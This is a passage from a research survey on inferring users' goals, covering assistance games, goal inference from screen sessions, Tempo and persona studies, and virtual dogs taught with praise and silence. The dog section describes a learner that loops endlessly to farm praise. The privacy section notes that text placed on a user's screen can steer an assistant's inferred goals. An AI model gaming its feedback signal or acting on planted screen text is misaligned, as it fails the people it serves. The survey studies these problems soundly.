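| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the imitation model typically assigned the player's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically assigned it about 1 in 200,000. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so guessing evenly among them would give a cross-entropy of about 9.9. The PPO model did worse because it assigned high probabilities to actions that people didn't take.

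The result therefore depends partly on the choice of β. At β = 0, noisy-rational choice gives every action equal probability, so a lower β would have scored better than this PPO model. But no single β can fix two other problems. The first is that the rule gives equally good actions equal probability. A house can be built equally well in many orders, but a real player may always finish one wall before starting the next.

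The second is that players differ in skill. Suppose half the players choose the best action 95% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time. A model with one β for everyone would predict the best action about 72% of the time for every player. After seeing a player choose the best action four times in a row, a model with memory could infer that she is probably skilled and raise its prediction to 92%. Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation model has such a memory, and removing it raised the cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. They suggest that memory lets one model represent players of different skill, although it may also help by capturing each person's habits.

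Skill can also change during a session. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant helped them when it had the correct model of how they learned, but one that assumed they were already choosing well, apart from random errors, could do worse than no assistant.

Imitation has its own weakness. A small error can put the simulated player in a situation that no recorded player faced, where it is likely to make another error. These errors add up, and the model builds much more slowly than people do. piKL corrects for this by searching for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what the imitation model would do. A simple rule with the same two ingredients would be:

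P(a | s, θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, imitation) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

If two blocks are equally useful but players choose the left one nine times in ten, this rule predicts the same split, whereas noisy-rational choice predicts an even one. The exponential makes an imitated action less likely if it would undo useful work. piKL reaches a similar compromise through search, with a single setting that controls the balance. Shifting weight from reward to imitation lowered its cross-entropy from 2.28 to 1.91, but also reduced the share of the house it built in ten minutes from 82% to 65%. The researchers chose a setting in between.

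They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero players did worst, and those trained with piKL players did best overall. A model of the player therefore has to capture people's habits as well as their ability to complete the task.

### Help for simulated and real players

In the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, trained with the piKL player from the table, against two assistants that learned by imitation. The first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the player's actions without seeing the plan. It acted only when it was confident, much like software that completes a programmer's code. The second started from this model and then learned to imitate the human assistant in the recordings.

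| Assistant | Player's actions | House built by assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | 90.0% |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions the simulated player had to take by 27%. But it had trained with this same player, which gave it an advantage over the other two assistants, so the study with real people is a better test.

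Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained to imitate a human, and with an expert human assistant. The researchers varied the order of the four conditions because people get faster with practice, and did not tell participants who or what was helping them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

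Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. The network had learned, without anyone programming the rule, that when a player breaks a block, similar blocks nearby are probably wrong too.

### What the game leaves out

The simulated player that AssistanceZero trained with was based on recordings of only five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The study with 16 other people is evidence that the assistant can help players outside this group, but a player with very different habits might get less help.

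The plan also never changes. Like the Linux volunteers, participants worked towards a goal the researchers had set, which makes the inference easier than in ordinary use.

The simulated player does little of the teaching that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. When piKL plans the player's actions, it assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so the player has no reason to place a block just to show the assistant what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both sides learn over many rounds. Its algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best pair of policies, minus a shortfall. The shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The proof assumes that the person also follows a suitable learning algorithm, which real users may not do.

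Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual method for chat assistants. In that method, people normally compare single responses, but more than half of a Minecraft assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The imitation-trained assistant represents only the stage before training on ratings, and it had only nine recorded sessions of human assistance to learn from, so its poor result shows little about what ratings could achieve. Other researchers try to help without inferring a goal, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024).

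Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train chat assistants. The actions would be messages, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a conversational game of this kind, with goals described in ordinary language. Its assistant weighs the value of an answer against the user's effort in reading the question and replying, much as Horvitz's method did for offers of help. The simulated user differs from the assistant's model of the user, to make the test more realistic.

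## Language models that describe a user's goal from phone and web sessions

A language model can describe a person's goal in its own words, so it does not need the fixed list of goals that limited the Linux recogniser. The model receives a record of a session on a phone or website, usually a screenshot for each step and a note of what the user tapped or typed. It writes a sentence such as "book a table for two at a sushi restaurant on Friday".

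The model infers a user's goal from what it learned in training about how and why people use software, without being given a planner or a probability for each action. A developer can therefore apply it to a new app without collecting new data, but cannot look up or correct the model's implicit probability that someone with a given goal would open a given menu.

### Reversing data made for software agents

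Testing such a model requires sessions with known goals, and developers of software agents had already collected thousands. They had recorded people performing assigned tasks on websites and phones to train agents to carry out instructions. To test goal inference, the model is given the recorded actions as input, and the original instruction serves as the correct answer.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) used two of these collections. Mind2Web has 2,350 website sessions averaging 7.3 steps, and AndroidControl has 15,283 Android app sessions averaging 5.5 steps.

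Instructions for agents often include details that no action could reveal. One AndroidControl user is hungry and wants an olive pizza from DoorDash, but her taps can't show that she is hungry. The Google researchers had a language model remove such remarks, then checked 100 of the cleaned descriptions by hand and still changed about 30% of them. Mind2Web is more reliable because its annotators checked that the recorded steps matched the task.

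### Summarising each step first

Cohen and colleagues wanted to use models small enough to run on a phone, so that screenshots could stay on the device. Small models did poorly when given a whole session at once and left out parts of it, so the researchers divided the work into two stages.

In the first stage, a model summarises one step at a time. Its input also includes the steps before and after, because the next screen often shows what a tap did. Each summary lists the important details on the screen and what the user did there. Small models tended to add guesses about the user's purpose, which could mislead the second stage. The researchers gave the model a separate field for these guesses and deleted the field before passing on the summaries.

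In the second stage, another model reads all the summaries and writes the goal. The researchers trained it on pairs of summaries and correct goals, but at first this taught it to invent plausible details, because some of the correct goals included details that were missing from the summaries. For example, the correct goal might be "book a window seat on Friday's flight to Los Angeles" when the summaries don't mention the seat. The researchers therefore had a large language model remove these details from the training goals, which would change this one to "book Friday's flight to Los Angeles".

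### Scoring a description fact by fact

A description can be partly right, so Cohen and colleagues split both the correct goal and the model's answer into separate facts. Suppose the correct goal has four facts: book a flight, to Los Angeles, on Friday, in a window seat. The model answers "book a nonstop flight to Los Angeles". Two of the answer's three facts are correct, so its precision is 0.67. It includes two of the four facts in the correct goal, so its recall is 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.57, and is high only when both are high.

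The table compares three methods. In the first, the model reasons through the whole session step by step before answering. In the second, it has been trained to state the goal directly from the session. The third is the two-stage method.

| Model and method | Web precision | Web recall | Web F1 | Phone F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, direct training | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
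| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two stages | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, reasoning | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, direct training | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, two stages | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The F1 scores are a little lower than the other columns imply, presumably because the researchers averaged each measure separately over the sessions.

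With two stages, the small Gemini model did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which costs over 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The small model's lead on the web data is hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the scoring program. On 100 phone sessions for which experts wrote new descriptions, the larger model scored slightly higher, 0.72 against 0.70.

Leaving out the neighbouring steps lowered the web F1 score from 0.75 to 0.71. Training on the original goals, with their unsupported details left in, lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76 but raised recall from 0.75 to 0.77. A model that adds plausible details will sometimes guess correctly, but an assistant that acts on a wrong guess could book the wrong flight.

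The first-stage summaries left out 16% of the correct facts, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that remained. The second model has no access to the screen, so it cannot recover a destination missing from the summary.

Newer models have replaced all three of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer small model might not need two stages, since Cohen and colleagues introduced them to work around a weakness that small models had at the time.

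### When the session does not reveal the goal

People find this task difficult too. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) had two people each describe the goals of 50 web sessions from Mind2Web and 50 phone sessions from Android in the Zoo. Two descriptions matched only if completing either task would also complete the other. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" match only partly, because buying the earliest ticket completes both tasks, but buying any other ticket completes only the second.

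| Descriptions compared | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Person and assigned goal | 80% | 76% |
| First person and second person | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and assigned goal | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 and assigned goal | 44% | 59% |

The figures of 80% and 76% measure people's agreement with the assigned goal, although Cohen and colleagues quote them as agreement between people. The difference matters for the phone sessions, where the two people nearly always agreed with each other but were at least partly wrong in about a quarter of cases.

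Most of these phone descriptions were too general. One user's task was to turn on the Wi-Fi, which was already on. She opened the settings, saw this and stopped, so the annotators inferred that she wanted to see the Wi-Fi settings. In a web session, someone had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, and both annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest one. They had made the same reasonable assumption, so their agreement was no evidence that it was right.

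Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who has to delete all emails from a certain sender when there are none. Suppose 80% of people who search their inbox for a sender want to read a message and 20% want to delete them all. If the search finds nothing, both kinds of user look at an empty list and stop. These actions are equally probable under both goals, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 80% and 20%. A better model cannot improve on these estimates, because nothing in the session distinguishes the two goals.

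The language models also included details in their descriptions of the goal that the user could only have learned during the session, a mistake that the people mostly avoided. If someone looking for recent news about Apple's stock opened a particular article, a model might write that she had wanted to read that article. An assistant that remembered this as her goal would take her back to the same article next week, when she wanted that week's news.

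Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that every session achieved its goal, and rejected 17% of the phone examples, mainly because those sessions had not. Their figures, like Blaylock's, therefore exclude most failed attempts.

### Tests from 2026

Microsoft researchers Verma and Counts (2026), in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*, also used two steps on Mind2Web, but gave the model text such as "[button] Done → CLICK", without screenshots. Their main results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They converted each description and each assigned goal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared them. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 is identical. For 86% of the descriptions, the correct goal was the closest of all 2,022.

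These scores look much better than those of Cohen and colleagues, but they measure something easier. In one session, the user had to create a shopping list at Walgreens and add four personal care items. The model's answer left out the number of items and added "shower essentials". That answer could still be closer to the correct goal than to any other, because few other tasks involved a Walgreens shopping list. A company could use the method to learn which tasks people commonly attempt, but these scores don't show whether an assistant could complete a task from the model's description.

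Workers in all these collections did tasks set by someone else. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the goals of people using their own phones. A smartphone manufacturer recorded how 90 volunteers used their phones for two months in 2024 and asked them to briefly state their purpose when they switched apps. The program must also find where one goal ends and the next begins, whereas earlier tests included those boundaries.

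Asking users their purpose each time they switch apps may split one goal into several. Someone who checks a restaurant's reviews, sends the address to a friend and then orders a taxi might give three purposes for one evening out.

Yan and colleagues used language models and software agents to extend these records to 72,511 goals and over 700,000 actions. Training small language models on this collection raised their accuracy score by 32 points for describing goals and by about 10 points for predicting the user's next goal. The models therefore learned patterns from the collection, but some of these patterns may come from the programs that generated the data.

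*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that generated sessions differ from real ones. The study labelled sessions at four levels, from single key presses to whole tasks. Software agents chose broadly similar methods to people, but did less correcting, looking for help and recovering from errors. Lumière's designers had treated these behaviours as important evidence. A model trained mainly on agents' sessions would have few examples of lost users, and might mistake their wrong turns for steps towards another goal.

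The same study found that blind and sighted people took very different low-level actions but largely used the same methods. For example, a blind user may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user clicks. A program that first translates key presses and clicks into what they accomplish should therefore work for a wider range of users.

### From a session to a life goal

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program should work together with the user to identify the goals behind her actions. In its example, someone updates a spreadsheet to see if she can afford to move to another city, and messages her partner about schools there. Each session has a simple goal, and together they suggest that she is planning to move, but they don't show why. She may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where she no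 longer feels she belongs.

The program Tempo takes screenshots of a person's computer and uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to organise them into four levels. It first describes single operations, such as reading a web page. It then groups operations that share a purpose into actions, even across apps. For example, it combines messaging a friend about football, searching for a player's retirement and reading his biography into one action, following up on the conversation. Actions with a common motive form activities that recur over several days. The top level consists of personal strivings, psychologist Robert Emmons's term for the long-term aims that a person keeps returning to.

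Before Tempo starts, the user answers 12 questions about her roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Later she can rewrite an inferred goal, move an activity to a different goal, merge two goals or delete one. Tempo must keep her changes when it next updates its description. In Bayesian terms, her answers help set the prior and her corrections are strong evidence, although Tempo calculates neither.

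Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own laptops for a week. The median participant supplied about 1,500 usable screenshots, or about three hours of active use. Participants then rated the inferred goals from −3 to +3 without knowing which version of the program had produced them. They gave 80% of the full version's goals an accuracy rating of at least 1. But the figure was 79% both for a version without the 12 answers and for one without the answers or the four levels.

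The versions differed more on other ratings. With the answers, 87% of the goals reflected the participant's priorities, compared with 73% without them. Organising the evidence into levels made the set of goals more representative as a whole. When participants rated whether the set reflected what mattered to them instead of what they happened to do, the version without levels averaged 0.07, and the two versions with levels averaged 0.57 and 0.79.

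These ratings measure whether people recognise themselves in a description, and people may do that too easily. Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, in which people accept a vague description of their personality as uniquely accurate. Several participants approved flattering goals without looking at the evidence. A stricter test would mix in goals inferred for other people and count how many of these the participants accepted.

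The 12 questionnaire answers also caused errors. One participant objected that they were not moving into software engineering, and another felt that Tempo had overinterpreted ordinary actions because of the answers. The record was also unbalanced, since people use their computers more for work than for their health or relationships. Some participants who rejected a goal could not say what the right one was, and wanted Tempo to suggest alternatives. They may not have had a settled goal for the program to infer.

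### Personas from shopping sessions

A description of a person's aims or character can be useful in programs other than the one that collected the evidence. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to write such descriptions, or personas, from the Amazon browsing records of 46 people who had also completed personality and shopping questionnaires.

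The language model Claude Opus 4.6 first identifies the alternatives the shopper could see at each step, because a choice reveals little unless the alternatives are known. It then generates beliefs that might explain the choice, such as a liking for subtle luxury when someone picks a decorative air freshener. The program keeps up to 50 varied beliefs and has the model write seven different personas, each of which could explain them. Producing the descriptions for one person costs about $79.

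To test the personas, the researchers asked a model to predict shoppers' next actions. Its predictions were exactly right 25.7% of the time with the inferred persona, 19.1% with no persona, and 17.1% with a persona written from interviews and questionnaires. The paper's text nevertheless states that both kinds of persona helped.

This result probably overstates how well the method works. The description of the test does not mention setting any sessions aside, so the inferred personas may have contained information from the sessions they helped to predict. Chen and colleagues did set sessions aside when they predicted which kinds of product 27 people would shop for later. In that test, predictions based on the inferred persona had the same F1 score, 0.57, as those made by asking the model to reason about the person's earlier sessions, but they ranked the likely categories somewhat better.

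Chen and colleagues also used the personas to estimate five personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. When the model gave a single interpretation, its average error was 0.95, which was worse than the 0.84 from guessing the published population average for everyone. They blame stereotypes, such as taking every careful shopper for an anxious introvert.

They reduced the error to 0.76 by combining the seven personas with the population average:

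estimate = (W × average of the personas' scores + α × population average) / (W + α)

Here W is the total weight of the personas, and the average of their scores is a weighted average. The weight α grows when the model rates the evidence as weak. Suppose the personas give a shopper an average of 2.0 for extraversion and the population average is 3.2. The estimate is 2.3 with strong evidence (say W = 3 and α = 1) and 2.9 with weak evidence (say W = 1 and α = 3).

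Much of the improvement may come from estimates moving towards the average rather than from learning about individuals. Predicting the average of these 46 people for every one of them gives an even lower error, 0.66. The average correlation between estimated and true traits was only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the real correlation may well be zero.

### Turning generated text into a probability

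To apply Horvitz's threshold for offering help, an assistant needs a probability that the user has a particular goal. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, not for the user's goals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit likelihood function and computes no posterior.

One way to estimate the probability of a goal is to have the model describe the same session many times. Suppose it writes "book the cheapest truck" four times, "book the lowest-priced truck" three times and "book a truck with 12-inch wheels" three times. Counting exact sentences gives "book the cheapest truck" a probability of 40%. The first two sentences mean the same thing, so counting them together gives that goal 70%. Berkovitch and colleagues' rule for matching descriptions could group such sentences, which would avoid the problem of duplicate options that Pitis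 describes.

But 70% is the share of the model's answers, which may differ from the share of users who want the cheapest truck. Answers can agree more often than they are correct. The two annotators agreed on 94% of the phone sessions, but their descriptions matched the assigned goals in only 76%. A program that used agreement between answers as its confidence would be overconfident by 18 percentage points on these sessions. On the web sessions, the annotators agreed on 81% and matched the assigned goals in 80%, so the program's confidence would be almost exactly right. A developer cannot tell in advance how closely agreement will match accuracy in a new app.

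Asking the model how confident it is does not avoid the problem, because its reply is also generated text. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model labels the evidence for each trait as strong, moderate or weak, and these labels help determine the weights in the formula. The formula keeps weak evidence from having too much influence only if the labels are accurate. Tempo also gives confidence scores to the goals it infers, but participants still found mistakes made with high confidence.

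Such scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. To check this, a developer would have to collect many predictions, ask the users what they had wanted, and compare the scores with how often the predictions were correct. The average accuracy rating in the Tempo study cannot replace this check, because a system can be right 80% of the time overall and still be no more accurate when its scores are high than when they are low.

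### From a goal to an offer of help

*FC-MIR*, by Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) at the phone maker vivo, describes a working assistant of this kind. The user starts a screen recording. The program removes blurred and repeated images, and joins the images from a scrolling page into one. A language model then infers her goal and suggests searches or tasks. If she selects one, a software agent carries it out.

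Removing 50% to 60% of the image data did not noticeably reduce performance, which matters on a phone with limited computing power. The models summarised goals well, but the researchers found their suggestions were not useful or surprising enough. For example, someone who has just booked a flight may not need a hotel suggestion because they already have a hotel. Yang and colleagues report that they deployed the system in the real world. Because the user starts the recording and chooses what happens next, a wrong guess does less harm than it would if the assistant interrupted her or acted on its own.

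Sapkota and colleagues built Tempo, a prototype that bases its suggestions on the long-term goals it infers for a user. In one example, the first author was looking at a service for monitoring a family's health and safety. A version without the inferred goals suggested comparing products. Tempo connected the browsing with the author's wish to stay close to family abroad and with an approaching university deadline. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes to finish the research and send the parents an update. This single example comes from one of Tempo's creators, so it does not show how often other people would welcome such advice.

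### Watching people's screens

Lumière recorded menus and clicks, whereas a screenshot can also contain bank details, medical results and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Cohen and colleagues' small models reduce the privacy risk by processing everything on the device. Tempo stores its screenshots and conclusions on the user's computer, but also sends screenshots to Google's cloud service, where the language model interprets them. Before sending them, a program on the computer deletes images that contain recognisable private information such as card numbers. A second filter estimates from the user's past behaviour what they would be willing to share. Users can also exclude apps or pause the recording.

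A description of a user's long-term goals may be more sensitive than the screenshots it was inferred from. A single screenshot shows one moment, but the description may reveal that she is planning to leave her job or her partner. Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting it like a password. They also cite earlier work in which spam emails changed a program's conclusions about its user. Anyone who can put text on a user's screen might therefore be able to influence the goals her assistant infers.

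Being watched also changed people's behaviour. One participant in the Tempo study worked harder than usual, another avoided distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. Tempo may therefore have inferred the goals they wanted to appear to have. Some participants became less aware of the program as the week went on, which probably made their behaviour more natural. But this lower awareness also made the privacy controls less effective, because people cannot pause a recording they have forgotten about. One participant forgot that Tempo was running and did not ask how it protected privacy until after the study had ended.

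## Teaching a virtual dog with praise, punishment and silence

Dog owners teach with treats, scolding and silence. Researchers have often used virtual dogs to study how a program should interpret this kind of feedback.

### A reward to collect or a comment on the action

The oldest approach treats praise as a reward. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first software agent to learn from both human reward and punishment was Cobot, which took part in conversations in an online text-based world. Cobot treated its users' feedback as reward and learned to maximise it.

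Praise can also be a comment on an action, meaning "that was right". The difference matters when a task takes several steps. Suppose an owner teaches a dog to follow a path into the house by giving it praise worth 1 for each step in the right direction. When the dog is on the last tile before the door, going in earns 1 and ends the lesson. Stepping back earns nothing, but it lets the dog walk forward again and earn an extra 1 before going in. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in immediately is worth 1, while stepping back first is worth 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. The same calculation applies whenever the dog returns to the last tile, so a dog that maximises praise will walk back and forth forever. A dog that takes praise as a comment will go in, because the owner has praised only forward steps.

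The owner could break the loop by praising the dog only when it enters the house, or by punishing each step back. In this example, the punishment would have to be greater than 0.71.

People who think of praise as a reward should therefore avoid creating such loops. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people avoid them. In the first experiment, 39 people taught 24 virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog took a single step on a grid of nine tiles. The participant then chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

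The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and three praises, to no response. They could then look for loops that, by the participant's own judgement, a dog would enjoy. They found at least one in the responses of 36 of the 39 participants. One loop followed the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. On a scale where the treats count as 1 and the shock as −1, the dog earned an average total of 1.20 from this loop.

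Participants might have meant a shock as an incentive and a scolding as a message. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical responses and half only spoken ones. Physical responses created a loop for 36 of 40 people, and spoken responses did so for 35 of 40.

Since each dog took only one step, no participant saw a dog going round in circles. In later experiments, people taught a dog that was programmed to improve, and then programs that learned from their feedback. The researchers report the same strong tendency to use feedback as communication. Experiments described in *Punishment* also suggest that people see punishment as communication, since they expected a punishment that carried a message but inflicted no loss to work as well as one that inflicted a loss.

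Only some people comment on individual actions, though. In the first experiment, the responses of 15 participants fitted this pattern, but another 16 tended to praise any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction. A program that treated the second group's praise as a comment on the action would learn that walking away from the house is right.

### Predicting the teacher's response

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, was the first widely used method to avoid these loops. It learns to predict the signal the teacher would give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the praise it could collect later. On the last tile before the door, it predicts 1 for going in and 0 for stepping back, so it goes in.

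TAMER still represents feedback as numbers, and a designer who does this must also choose a number for silence. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) explains why 0 is an awkward choice. It is higher than the −1 for punishment, so the program might repeat the action, but lower than the +1 for praise, so the program might try another. Similarly, if "ok" counts as 1, the designer cannot tell from the teacher's behaviour whether "good" should count as 3 or 17.

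### Silence as evidence

A trainer's silence can tell a dog that it was wrong if the trainer only gives treats, or that it was right if the trainer only scolds. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), a method that interprets silence according to the teacher's habits. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account.

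SABL assumes that the teacher first judges whether the action was right, then decides whether to respond. Three numbers describe her:

- ε is her error rate, the probability that she misjudges the action.
- μ₊ is the probability that she stays silent after an action she thinks was right.
- μ₋ is the probability that she stays silent after an action she thinks was wrong.

These give the probability of each response:

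| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Silence has two terms because it can follow either judgement. Suppose a teacher has an error rate of 0.05, leaves 90% of the actions she thinks right unpraised, and leaves only 10% of those she thinks wrong unpunished. Then:

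P(silence | right) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

P(silence | wrong) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence raises the probability that it was right to 86%. For a teacher with the opposite habits, who praises most right actions and ignores most wrong ones, silence lowers that probability to 14%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or a wrong action, so it is not evidence of either.

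The evidence from praise and punishment doesn't depend on the teacher's habits in this way. With an error rate of 0.05, praise is always 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, because the factor 1 − μ₊ cancels in the ratio.

If a dog can run in four directions and one is right, each has a prior probability of 25%. Silence from the teacher who mostly punishes raises the probability of the direction the dog chose to 67%, while silence from the teacher who mostly praises lowers it to 5%. SABL keeps a separate set of these probabilities for each situation and takes the most probable action. If the teacher gives several signals for one action, SABL counts only the last, so she can correct a mistaken signal immediately.

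This model can treat one action as more likely to be right than another, but not as better. It also cannot represent a teacher who has become distracted. If a teacher mostly punishes, two silences in a row raise the probability that an action is right from 50% to 97%, although she may have looked away. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear during live training whether a user is teaching or just watching.

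### Inferring the teacher's habits

SABL requires values for μ₊ and μ₋, but a teacher's habits are rarely known in advance. A second version, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates both values while it learns the task.

Suppose praise has already made it clear that the dog should run left when a rat comes from the left. If the teacher stayed silent most of the times the dog ran the wrong way, her silence is probably a bad sign when rats come from other directions too. I-SABL uses a standard method called expectation maximisation to apply this reasoning to everything the teacher has done:

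- Start with a random guess about the right action in each situation.
- Work out how probable each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ is if that guess is correct.
- Use those probabilities to score every action, and make the highest-scoring action in each situation the new guess.
- Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

Leaving out a factor that is the same for every action, the score is:

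score = α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the average of ln(P(silence | right) / P(silence | wrong)) over the possible habits, weighted by their probability. With an error rate of 0.05, α is about 2.9. If the program assigns all the probability to a teacher who praises most right actions and ignores most wrong ones, as in the example above, β is about −1.8, and each silence counts against an action about 60% as much as a punishment would. If the teacher has the opposite habits, β is +1.8 and each silence counts in the action's favour. When both kinds of teacher are equally probable, β is close to 0 and silence has little effect.

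### How people taught the dog

In two online studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The volunteers included students and members of dog-training forums. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and the volunteer could press a key to reward or punish it. Volunteers ended each session when they thought the dog had learned the task or could not improve.

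Loftin and colleagues classified each session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and whether the teacher responded to more than half of its wrong ones. They then ran the same task with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Style | Usual response to right actions | Usual response to wrong actions | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
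|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The 2014 paper describes the 227 volunteer sessions as participants, but only 169 people took part in the two studies.

The share of reward-focused teachers depends on who is teaching. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to teach this way, as trainers of real dogs are commonly advised to do. The paid workers had a different incentive, a bonus if the learner got at least 90% of the situations right. The researchers also left out paid sessions in which the learner got less than half of the situations right. This may have removed some teachers who often stayed silent, because half of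 the possible learners ignored silence and would have learned slowly from them.

The learner's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, although Loftin and colleagues conclude that such conditions did influence people.

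Teachers also made mistakes. Volunteers praised a wrong action or punished a right one in about 8.5% of their responses, compared with 3.4% for paid workers who taught the dog or the robot. One volunteer kept pressing the wrong button at first, and another had trouble with timing.

Both versions of SABL assume that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout a session. In the first study, 85% of sessions had the same style in both halves. But one participant began by rewarding every right action, then rewarded only some of them at random as the dog improved. Early in the session, this teacher's silence meant "wrong", but later it meant very little.

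### How well the dog learned

The first study compared SABL with two programs that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The second study compared SABL with I-SABL. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. The table shows how often the dog learned the right response to all 12 positions.

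| Program | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, silence ignored | 17% | |
| Numbers, silence counted as 0 | 19% | |
| SABL, assuming a balanced teacher | 53% | 23% |
| I-SABL | | 50% |

SABL also took significantly fewer steps than the two number-based programs to get three-quarters of the positions right, and to get all of them right. This advantage can't have come from interpreting silence, because SABL assumed a balanced teacher and so learned nothing from silence, like the first program in the table. One remaining difference is that the number-based programs added up all the signals a person gave for an action, while SABL used only the last. If someone pressed "punish" by mistake and then "reward", SABL recorded a reward and the other programs recorded 0.

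The second study is better evidence that silence is useful. I-SABL was no faster than SABL at getting half or three-quarters of the positions right, but took significantly fewer steps to get all of them right. Loftin and colleagues expected this pattern, since the program needs some explicit feedback before it can infer the teacher's habits. SABL probably did worse than in the first study because far more participants were experienced dog trainers, who often stayed silent after a mistake. The researchers did not test the number-based programs in the second study.

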